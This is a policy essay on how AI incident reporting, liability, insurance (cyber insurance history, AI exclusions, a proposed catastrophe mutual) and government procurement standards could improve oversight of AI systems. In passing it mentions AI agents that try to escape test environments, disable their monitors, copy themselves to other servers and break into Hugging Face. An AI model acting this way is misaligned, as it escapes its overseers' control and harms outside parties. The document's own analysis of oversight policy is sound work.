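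Aviation has had a protected reporting system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report a dangerous mistake or near miss to NASA, which isn't their regulator. NASA removes identifying details and adds many of the reports to a public database. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which investigators handle separately.

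A similar scheme for AI could protect reports of near misses while keeping full liability for harm. It would cover a report that an agent tried and failed to leave its test environment, but not the July intrusion, which OpenAI would have had to disclose to Hugging Face.

The analogy with aviation is weaker when it comes to protecting individuals who report problems. Aviation's system protects individual pilots, who may report a problem even when their airline would prefer silence. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a model disable its monitor might not qualify, although older whistleblower laws could still help.

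Protection also needs to come with a penalty for not looking, or a company could save money by neither monitoring nor reporting. Suppose outsiders discover a fifth of the incidents that the developer misses. The better monitor catches five more incidents a year, so it prevents one outside discovery a year on average. A fine of more than $700,000 per discovery would then make the monitor worth buying, even if reports still cost $300,000. The RAISE Act partly addresses this, because the reporting period starts once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, even if it hasn't formally concluded so. But a developer that never collects the facts can still avoid the duty to report.

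A fine of this kind works only if outsiders find enough of the missed incidents. Home Depot apparently learned of its breach from a journalist, months after the breach began. Both states let members of the public report AI incidents, but a victim often won't know that an AI agent was involved, let alone who developed it. Requiring agents to identify their developer when they use other companies' systems would help with ordinary mistakes, though an agent trying to hide might not comply.

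The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage, so it misses most failures that only a developer can see. In 2024 Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed combining mandatory reports of serious harm, voluntary reports of lesser problems and reports from the public. Government reports could fill many of the gaps if officials published the details other developers need to prevent the same failure.

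Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to put reporting ahead of liability, because nobody yet has good data on which AI safeguards work. American breach laws gave cyber insurers some of their first usable data, but most other kinds of attack went unreported for another two decades. Learning more from AI incidents would require a database that records what the agent did, which monitor was watching and whether it raised an alarm. The database would also need to include near misses that a monitor stopped, because failures alone don't show how often a safeguard succeeds.

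## Cyber insurance and the insurers' retreat from AI

People learned from breach letters whom to sue, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs and only $170,000 on notifying people. The paper's explanation of why cyber insurance did little for security is now the main argument against relying on insurance to make AI safer.

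### The hope of 2012

On 22 October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought about 60 insurers, risk managers, security specialists, academics and officials to a workshop in Arlington, Virginia. The department's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) quotes an earlier government paper that called insurance a potentially "effective, market-driven way of increasing cybersecurity". Insurers would charge careful companies less, and companies would improve their security to get the discount. Insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, and they could update their terms every year, while a new regulation might take a decade.

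Finan (2016), who had led this work, told Congress in *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Risk Management* that the department had hoped insurers would identify the digital equivalent of sprinklers, which fire insurers demand and building codes often require. After further workshops, he concluded that insurers might do so one day but "are not there yet".

An example shows what the officials wanted. Suppose a company expects to lose $200,000 a year to attacks, and a control costing $50,000 would halve that loss. Without insurance, the company would buy the control. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would save nothing by buying the control, which is a case of moral hazard. If the insurer takes $70,000 off the premium of companies that have the control, the company gains $20,000 and the insurer gains $30,000.

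The discount works only if the insurer can verify which companies have the control. The company and the insurer gain $50,000 between them, so no discount is worthwhile if checking costs more than that. The insurer also has no reason to reward a control that protects only third parties, unless those third parties could make the company pay for their losses.

### Why premiums didn't reward security

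Cyber insurers had little data. Fire insurers had a century of claims, while cyber insurers had plenty of public information only on breaches of personal data. They told Finan that they couldn't estimate losses from attacks on power grids or factories without claims, and that they received no claims because nobody had written policies covering such attacks.

The data also went out of date, because attackers changed their methods when their targets improved their defences. Fire insurers have less of this problem, because a sprinkler that worked last year will probably work this year.

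Insurers then had to judge each customer, mostly by questionnaire. Finan found that they usually asked only 20 to 25 basic questions, to weed out the worst-prepared companies. Questionnaires later grew longer, but Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Some questions are hard for even an honest customer to answer. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of annual spending on IT security, which many companies don't separate from the rest of their IT budget.

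Insurers would have learned more from a proper inspection, but customers dislike inspections, and an insurer that required them could lose business to one that didn't. So most insurers base prices on a company's revenue and industry. That can keep an insurer profitable, because larger companies tend to have larger losses. But the company in the example would pay the same premium with or without the $50,000 control.

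Insurers also worried about many customers having losses at once. A fire usually damages property in one place, but a flaw in Windows or an outage in Amazon's cloud can hurt companies around the world. One underwriter said at Finan's workshops that a single event affecting hundreds of clients could put the insurer out of business. Insurers protected themselves with exclusions and low limits, typically between $1 million and $50 million per policy in 2012.

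A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, and see the insurers' surprise as a sign of how little they had understood the risk they were insuring.

### What insurers did after the ransomware surge

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees with much of this history but thinks it stops too soon. According to Trout, insurers came to agree on certain controls that customers must have to buy a policy, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. They also began scanning customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on an annual questionnaire.

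Requiring a security control is easier than pricing it, because an insurer can be fairly sure that multi-factor authentication is worth having without knowing whether it merits a 5% discount or a 30% one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, suggests that insurers might have reduced the ransomware surge if they had been able to spread such controls earlier. That is plausible, but it also means that insurers, who were supposed to help prevent losses, acted after the losses had occurred.

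Security leaders interviewed for ITPro's *Want cheaper cyber insurance?* say that improving their resilience cut their premiums. But Ilia Kolochenko, an expert quoted in the same article, says prices fell because some companies gave up on insurance after bad experiences with it, and insurers had to offer better terms to win customers. A company that improved its security while prices were falling for everyone could easily give its own efforts too much credit.

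Trout also points to insurers' profits, usually measured by the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. Insurers generally aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4%. The CrowdStrike outage cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion but didn't raise premiums much. Trout blames the bad years of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected connections. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that the surge in ransomware claims began in 2019.

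Healthy profits show that insurers charge enough in total but, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concedes, they don't show that insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones. Trout replies that even a crude premium makes risky activity more expensive. A premium that rises with the number of agents a company runs will discourage the company from running more, but it won't encourage the company to monitor the ones it has.

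Cyber insurance also covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses in the economy, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But among customers with cyber policies, 92% of the potential losses they reported fell within their coverage, according to a study cited by the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry. An insurer has little influence over a company it doesn't insure, or over losses far above a policy's limit.

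### Did insured companies become safer?

Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2023* (2023) cites a survey in which companies with cyber insurance had fewer breaches. This could be true even if insurance made no company safer, because insurers turn away some of the riskiest applicants.

Suppose 50 of 100 companies have good security and a 10% chance of a breach, while the other 50 have poor security and a 30% chance. Insurers accept 40 of the good companies and 10 of the poor ones. On average, 14% of the insured companies and 26% of the uninsured ones will have a breach, although no company has changed its security.

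Forrester's survey offers better evidence of what insurers do after an attack. Among companies with cover, 70% said their insurer required them to choose service providers, such as incident response firms, from its own list. Quick expert help can limit the damage to the company and to outsiders. It may also make a company less worried about having a breach.

The best data on individual controls come from Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched its clients' claims with their answers to a detailed security questionnaire. "Hardening", which means applying secure settings to computers and servers, was linked to a much larger reduction in incidents than any other control. Companies that had automated it were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that hadn't. Marsh McLennan (2023) announced this as a "direct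 link" between controls and reduced risk.

The word "direct" overstates the finding. StrategicRisk's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective* explains that the ranking is based on correlation. A company that automates its security settings probably has a good security team, which will do many other useful things. The companies also assessed themselves. Timing is another problem because a company that buys a control because of a breach can look like one that was breached despite having it.

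The ranking also changed. Marsh's 2025 follow-up, *Incident response planning emerges key cybersecurity control reducing cyber risk*, found that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals ranked fourth, according to TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025), behind software that watches individual computers, logging and monitoring, and staff training. Hardening, which had ranked first by a wide margin two years earlier, was no longer in the top three. Attackers may have changed their methods, or the measurements may be unstable.

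The high rank of logging and monitoring is encouraging for AI oversight. The data may even understate their value, because a company with good logs will notice incidents that another would miss, and so will make more claims. But the result doesn't carry over directly, because an AI agent that hides what it is doing is a different problem from an intruder on a network.

Marsh's data also suggest that insurers' demands had limited effect. The 2023 study looked only at types of control that insurers commonly require, including patching (installing fixes for known flaws), yet only 24% of the companies had patching in place to the study's standard.

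Insurers could run a much better test with records they already have. Policies renew on different dates, so when an insurer starts to require a control, some customers must adopt it in January and others not until December. If the January group has fewer incidents than the December group before December, the control is probably the reason. An AI insurer could run the same test when it first requires a monitor.

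### Silent coverage and AI exclusions

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI and don't mention it. If a company's AI agent ruins a customer's accounts, the company's insurer may have to pay under an ordinary liability policy, although it never charged for that risk. Cyber risk was in much the same position until the early 2000s, when insurers started excluding it from general policies and selling separate policies for it.

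Insurers are now preparing to do this with AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, has written optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. More than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have asked to use AI exclusions this year. In April The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to Allen's report for the Washington think tank CSIS. Allen calls this "regulating by withdrawal".

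Phillips (2026) notes in the opinion piece *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that not all of these insurers have put the exclusions they are permitted to use into their policies. Others have kept their old wording and are waiting to see what happens. Phillips worries most that a broad exclusion could let an insurer refuse a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if an employee's mistake was the main cause. That would take away cover that companies have had for years, since most office software now includes some AI.

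Exclusions could make some companies more careful. A deployer with silent coverage pays the same premium whether or not it monitors its agents. If its insurer excludes AI, the deployer has to pay for its own AI losses, so it has a reason to prevent them, like the uninsured company that would buy the $50,000 control. This works only for companies that can pay for those losses. A start-up with few assets has little more to lose than before, and the people it harms no longer have an insurer that might compensate them.

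A few specialists sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. In June, CFC added such cover to seven types of policy. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. The limits on these policies are still small, at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The largest developers need far more than that. OpenAI reportedly has cover of roughly $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case, and has had to pay part of it itself because its insurance didn't cover it all. Anthropic also warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Lawyers include even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning isn't a forecast.

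In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Catherine Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham predict that fears about insuring AI will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. Cyber insurance also began with small, narrow policies, and they put the American cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion. AI cover may well grow too, but cyber insurance grew for years while doing little to reward good security, so a large AI insurance market wouldn't necessarily make AI safer.

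### Why insurers find AI hard to cover

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria from the Swiss actuary Baruch Berliner. They include whether losses happen at random, how large and frequent they are, whether customers can afford the premium, and whether the law allows the cover. According to Allen, a 2025 assessment by the insurance industry's own researchers found that generative AI fails three of them outright: maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry. (Allen gives two different counts of the criteria that AI only partly meets, so it's safer to rely on the three failures.)

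The maximum loss is a problem because so many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects $10 million in claims a year on average. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $20 million will be enough in all but one or two years in a thousand. If all 1,000 use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer still expects $10 million a year, but it has to be ready to pay $1 billion.

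Reserves cost money because investors want a return on them. If each dollar in reserve costs the insurer five cents a year, it has to charge about $11,000 per policy when losses are independent and $60,000 when they happen all at once. Many deployers would refuse to pay $60,000 to insure against an average loss of $10,000. An insurer could lower the price by covering deployers that use different models, but with so few leading developers it couldn't spread the risk very widely.

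AI risk falls short on loss frequency because insurers need a reasonable number of past losses to estimate future ones, and AI models change every few months. Information asymmetry may be the easiest of the three problems to reduce. Insurers often can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether it has the controls it describes. Allen thinks every other failure would be easier to fix if insurers could check these things.

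Trout thinks the lack of data is a weaker objection than it sounds. Every new risk starts without a record of losses, and it's much cheaper to test an AI system by attacking it than to do the same with a nuclear power plant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that much of the data on AI failures should be less sensitive than data on cyberattacks, and more like the records of equipment and operator failures in aviation. This is probably true of a chatbot that gives wrong prices, but it's less convincing for rare failures, which can take thousands of tests to rule out.

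### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops standards and insurance for AI. He says he did his research before joining and that AIUC didn't fund it. AIUC would still benefit if governments relied more on insurance, so his conclusions deserve a little extra scrutiny, though he is frank about how often insurance fails.

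His framework starts from the care a company takes without insurance. In an ideal market, a company would already have good reasons to take the right amount of care, so insurance could only make things worse. Real companies often take too little care, perhaps because they couldn't pay for a disaster or are racing a rival. Insurance creates moral hazard, weakening a company's reasons for care because somebody else will pay, but the insurer may also inspect the company, set conditions or fund research. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts add more care than moral hazard takes away.

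Suppose the right amount for a developer to spend on safety is $10 million a year. The figures below are invented, and all are in millions of dollars:

| | Developer that couldn't pay for a disaster | Developer whose customers punish every accident |
|---|---|---|
| Spending without insurance | 4 | 9 |
| Change because the insurer will pay | −2 | −2 |
| Change because of the insurer's demands | +5 | +1 |
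| Spending with insurance | 7 | 8 |

Insurance helps in the first case and does harm in the second, although the second developer still spends more. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most when it covers rare disasters that hit people who aren't customers, since they can't protect themselves by avoiding a product with a bad reputation. In 2025 he gave the example of a model under test that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following summer did something similar on a smaller scale.

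Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern reasonably well. Cover for small, frequent spills seems to have sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced such disasters. Trout suggests that insurers make more effort when a single loss could seriously hurt them. Insurers can also justify the cost of sending an engineer for a large policy, but not for a small one.

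Trout acknowledges that the framework is limited because liability insurers care only about harm their customers may have to pay for. Hugging Face chose not to sue, so a liability insurer would have owed it little or nothing and would have had little reason to demand better monitoring because of the incident. An insurer may also find it cheaper to cut its costs by hiring good lawyers than by improving monitoring. Trout therefore wants clearer and stricter liability alongside the insurance.

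Stricter liability would have its own costs. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many injured people already have health insurance or other cover. If companies have to insure against the same injuries, customers pay for that cover twice, through their own premiums and through higher prices. This concern applies when a chatbot injures its users, but much less when an agent damages a business that has no insurance against harm from AI.

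### A compulsory mutual for catastrophes

Trout doubts that the market will produce the right kind of insurance by itself. A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one, and few insurers want to sell the cover. He compares two ways of making it compulsory:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
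| What the policy covers | Mostly ordinary harms | Named catastrophes, which the insurer can't exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the company's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer that the company doesn't own alone |
| Likely result | Insurers charge by size and wait for claims | One specialist insurer studies the risk in advance |

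He thinks the broad version would do little good, which is roughly what Schwarcz and Wolff would predict from cyber insurance. The rule about subsidiaries matters because large companies often insure themselves through one. Google's parent company and Microsoft both have such subsidiaries, and an insurer wholly owned by its customer is unlikely to restrain that customer.

Existing insurers probably wouldn't sell the cover that the narrow version requires. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, and that supply would probably run out well before $2 billion. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Ordinary cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

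His preferred solution is a mutual, in which the frontier developers would insure one another and share any surplus. Each would then have a reason to object if another became reckless. If they refused to set one up, the government could force ordinary insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

A mutual with so few members couldn't rely on premiums alone. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing $10 billion in damage. They would each owe $100 million a year in premiums, and the mutual would need 20 years to save enough for one disaster. Until then, the members would need outside insurers, a government guarantee, or an agreement to pay $2 billion each after a disaster. The last option would give them the strongest reason to watch one another.

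American nuclear power works partly in this way. Ordinary insurance covers the first $500 million or so of damage to the public from an accident, and the operators of all the country's reactors then share the cost up to a total of about $16 billion. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A separate mutual insurer covers damage to the plants themselves.

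Trout also credits nuclear insurers with judging risk well when they had little data. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Serious incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit. But the government also inspects every plant and can shut one down, so it's hard to tell how much of the decline is due to insurers.

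An AI model differs from a reactor in several ways that make this precedent weaker:

- A reactor accident starts at one site. A widely used model can fail in thousands of companies on the same day, and nobody can switch off all the copies if some are running on stolen or freely released weights.
- A reactor changes little in 20 years, so inspectors can learn its weaknesses. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may be harder to monitor.
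- Nuclear law channels public liability towards the plant's operator. After an AI accident, the developer and the deployer may spend years arguing about who is responsible.

Negligence law could also give the mutual a reason to keep standards low. A better monitor would reduce harm, but it could make every member that hadn't installed it look careless. Trout recognises this and sees it as another argument for strict liability. The members are also fierce rivals, and they would have to let the mutual's inspectors see models and safety problems that they hide from one another.

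Even $2 billion of cover is only 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster. The mutual would exist more to pay for inspectors with a strong reason to find problems early than to compensate victims. Such inspectors are worth having, but a government could also pay for them directly. Schwarcz and Wolff think rules set in advance, requiring tests, audits and reports, are the only realistic way to change how companies protect their models. Trout replies that regulators know no more about AI risk than insurers do, and may react more slowly.

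The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff write mostly about insurance that companies buy in a competitive market, and their pessimism about it seems justified. Trout's best case depends on a law that specifies who must insure, against what, for how much and with whom. A legislature able to pass that law could probably also require monitoring directly. Both sides want companies to report more incidents, which would help insurers and regulators.

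### Government backstops

Some losses would be too large even for a mutual. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or charged so much that large building projects stalled. The US government then agreed to share future losses. Participants in the 2012 workshop wanted a similar arrangement for a "cyber hurricane", and insurers have asked for one several times since, without success. Allen wants Congress to prepare a scheme for AI modelled on the nuclear one, and to introduce it in stages.

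A free government guarantee would make moral hazard worse, since a developer would keep the profits from taking risks while taxpayers covered the largest losses. A flat charge wouldn't solve this. Trout criticises the American fund for oil spills because its main income is a fixed tax per barrel, which careful and careless oil companies pay alike. A fixed fee on AI computing would likewise cover victims' losses without giving anyone a reason to buy a better monitor. A discount for developers that passed an inspection would help, but the government would need inspectors it could trust.

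### What underwriters ask for

Some AI insurers have begun to set conditions for coverage. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI before they will cover it. Trout suggests that insurers could also refuse to cover an agent that lacks protection against malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Insurers that rely on questions alone would repeat the early history of cyber insurance, because a company can say it monitors its agents even if nobody reads the alerts.

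AIUC tries to go further with its standard, AIUC-1. It asks companies to log their agents' actions and outputs in enough detail to investigate an incident, and to have an outside party regularly attack the agents to look for weaknesses. An insurer can then consider whether a company is certified under the standard when deciding whether to offer cover and at what price. Logs would also help the insurer settle claims, so it has a reason to insist on them even when a company's lawyers would rather the company kept none.

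Smaller AI companies have a commercial reason to adopt the safeguards that insurers require. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, explains that these companies buy insurance to reassure large customers and can't get it without the safeguards. It describes how the process should work but doesn't report how many companies added a monitor or started keeping logs because an insurer asked them to. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded AIUC, so they have a financial interest in the argument.

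That number would be worth collecting, and it shouldn't be hard to get. An insurer could record which monitors and logs each company had when it first applied, then check again a year later. It would also need to compare these companies with similar uninsured ones, because many would have bought better monitors anyway as their agents took on more work. Careful companies also find it easiest to get a certificate, so without the comparison the standard would look more effective than it is.

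Even if insured companies buy more oversight, much of it may protect their customers rather than outsiders. An insurer will only ask whether an agent might attack someone else's network if it expects to pay for the damage. Often it won't expect to, because coverage limits are low and more policies are excluding AI.

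## Government purchasing rules, from the Orange Book to AI contracts

An insurer can demand better monitoring only from companies that want its cover, while a government can demand it from any company that wants its business. A government can also pay the extra cost. The US government has used its purchases to push for more secure computers since the early 1980s, and since April 2025 it has been setting similar conditions for AI.

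### What a large buyer can do

A large buyer can spread the cost of designing and testing a secure product over many copies. Suppose a vendor must spend $10 million once to meet a security standard. A hospital buying 100 copies would have to pay an extra $100,000 for each, compared with $500 for a government buying 20,000. Once the government covers the fixed cost, the vendor can afford to sell the same version to the hospital at the ordinary price. A hospital that can't test the product itself can also rely on the government's results.

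This worked for secure telephones. The National Security Agency (NSA) had five companies compete to design one, and three of them went on to manufacture it. The price fell from over $10,000 to about $2,000, according to *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 National Academies report. A secure phone is useless unless the person at the other end has one too, so in 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand, mostly to lend to its contractors.

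A vendor will meet the standard only if its profit from government sales exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose it sells $100 million of software a year, 5% of it to the government, and keeps 80 cents of each dollar as profit. Losing its government sales would cost it $4 million a year. If the standard costs $3 million a year, the vendor will comply. But if testing also delays each new version, and the delay loses 2% of its other sales, the total cost rises to about $4.5 million and the vendor will stop selling to the government. Alternatively, it could sell the government an old version that has passed the tests and sell the new one to everybody else.

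### The Orange Book

The Defense Department wanted computers that could hold secret files even when some users lacked clearance to read them. In August 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which defined classes of security. Earlier plans had relied on government contractors to build such systems, but the department now invited commercial vendors to submit their products for a rating.

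| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Groups of users can control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual users can control access, and the system records what they do | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels secret data and enforces the labels whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 | As B1, with a formal security model and attempts to break in | 6 |
| B3 | As B2, with a small, tamper-resistant core that checks every request | 5 |
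| A1 | As B3, with a mathematical proof that the design matches the policy | 4 |

The counts come from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history by one of the people who reviewed the criteria before publication. The counts include repeat evaluations of the same product.

An NSA centre did the evaluations at the taxpayer's expense. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Anderson's security textbook, says that an evaluation could take two or three years and that rated products were usually one or two generations behind the market. Evaluators often had little experience of complex systems. A staff member told the National Academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." By 1990 the centre was finishing about five evaluations a year.

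Vendors also couldn't be sure what they had to do to earn a given rating. IBM expected a C2 rating for its RACF product, which an early draft of the criteria had named as an example of that class. RACF received C1, reportedly because it didn't ensure that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. One entry on the evaluators' discussion forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators asked for more design documents than the Orange Book required, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers didn't use.

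Meanwhile, agencies kept buying products without ratings, so vendors could see that they weren't losing sales by ignoring the ratings. The Air Force adopted a secure database from Sybase that would be in use for about a year before any official opinion on it appeared. The NSA did much the same with an email filter for classified networks. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls that the filter never completed its A1 evaluation, partly because the agency wasn't set up to pay for one at the time. The National Academies' committee examined 30 government tenders from 1989. Only 13 specified official security standards, and five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement from one tender for personal computers because no product met it.

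A simpler rule did better. In 1987 the government told agencies to have C2 protection on shared computers with sensitive data by 1992, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Completed evaluations rose from three in 1989 to 17 in 1994. Most vendors submitted their standard operating system instead of a special government edition, so private customers got the same security features. Lipner thinks it's an open question whether vendors would have added those features anyway.

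The higher classes attracted few products. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security evaluation in 1990 because it thought the market was too small, and IBM gave its B2 system away. Lipner concludes that the government wasn't a big enough customer to change how vendors built products, which fits the 5% example. But the features were also a problem. In a navy experiment, email was almost unusable under the higher classes' strict rules, so even a much larger government customer might have struggled to get people to use such systems. The lower C2 class required only what carefully configured commercial systems could already do, or nearly do.

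### The Common Criteria

European governments had their own evaluation schemes, and vendors disliked paying to go through several. In the late 1990s the Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced these schemes and the Orange Book. More than thirty countries now recognise its certificates, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how evaluations fail. A vendor can therefore pay for one evaluation and use it to sell to many governments.

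The vendor now paid for the evaluation and chose the laboratory. In 2006 American vendors could choose among ten laboratories and negotiate the price. Anderson called this the "critical perverse incentive", because a vendor would look for the laboratory that would evaluate its product least strictly. The vendor also had considerable influence over what the laboratory examined. Windows and Linux received certificates for very restricted configurations, typically a workstation with no network connection. Under the American scheme, a vendor whose product had a faulty security feature could fix the feature or remove it from the evaluation.

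The purchasing rule still affected vendors. From July 2002, agencies had to buy evaluated security products for systems that handle classified information. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, counted about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 and 127 four years later. Officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But the scheme kept no statistics on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. Without those statistics, nobody could show that evaluated products were safer overall.

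Old versions remained a problem. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the listed products weren't the latest versions. A Cisco manager complained in FCW's *GAO* (2006) that a product could be obsolete by the time it won approval. An AI model may change several times during an evaluation of that length. A certificate for an old version can also make a buyer less safe. Anderson's chapter describes hospitals that had to keep an outdated, insecure configuration because it was the approved one. Attackers used their PCs in an early attack that flooded websites with traffic.

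Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. In 2014 the American scheme replaced broad evaluations of operating systems with narrow tests of specific features because the benefit didn't justify the cost. Researchers have also found serious flaws in products with high-level certificates, and defeated a certified card terminal with a paperclip through a small hole in its case. *sec-certs* (2023), however, compared Common Criteria documents with a public list of vulnerabilities and found that certain requirements go with fewer and less severe flaws. This is only a correlation, but a government could use the same method to find out which AI requirements are worth keeping.

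For spacecraft and nuclear weapons, NASA and the US Department of Energy have hired a competitor of the company that built the system to check it, and paid the competitor according to how many bugs it found. An agency buying an important AI system could do the same, though it would have to prevent the competitor from padding its count with trivial bugs.

### Defence contractors: from promises to certificates

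The Defense Department also worries about the security of its suppliers, who keep plans and technical data on their own networks. From the end of 2017, contractors with such data had to meet 110 security requirements, but the department mostly relied on their own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general visited a small sample of contractors and found that they didn't consistently use basic protections such as strong passwords and multi-factor authentication.

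In late 2020 the Defense Department began asking contractors to score their own cybersecurity on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, reported 104 in January 2021. Eighteen months later a consultant told the company its true score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

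The government sued under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover up to three times its loss, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Employees who report the fraud receive a share, and the person who reported MORSECORP got $851,000. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 after its former head of cybersecurity sued. Unlike plaintiffs in most lawsuits over bad security, the government doesn't have to show that anybody stole data.

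Suppose a contractor can save $500,000 by reporting protections it doesn't have, and would pay $4.6 million if caught. Lying would lose money on average if the chance of being caught is above 11%. An outsider would rarely notice the lie, but the contractor's own security staff would, and the law gives them a strong reason to report it.

The department announced a further check in 2019, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). After several redesigns, it took effect on 10 November 2025. In Phase 1, contractors still assess themselves and a senior official vouches for the result. Phase 2, due a year later, would have required many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor every three years. The department expected about 76,600 companies to need a certificate eventually, but only a few hundred had one when Phase 1 began.

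The department estimated that certification would cost roughly $105,000 per three-year cycle for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one, not counting the protections themselves. For a small company that sells the department $500,000 a year at a 10% profit, that is about $35,000 a year, or 70% of its profit on those sales. Under CMMC each supplier has to pay for its own certification, whereas a software vendor can spread the cost of one certificate over every copy it sells.

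On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 after government research suggested that it would drive many companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion. A consultation then drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of the responses came from companies that would have had to pay for compliance. In late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

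The 110 requirements still apply, and the department says it will check compliance through self-assessments and some inspections of its own. Most contractors in a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, already had a certificate or were still working towards one (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). They may expect large defence companies to ask for certificates whatever the government does. Two other industry surveys are less reassuring. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes contractors who were increasingly confident that they complied but less able to prove it.

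### A promise about secure software

The federal government tried a cheaper approach with ordinary software. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company whose products many agencies used. President Biden ordered new purchasing rules the next year. Under a 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), software makers had to sign a form stating that they followed secure development practices, such as protecting the computers used to build their programs. Agencies began collecting the forms in 2024.

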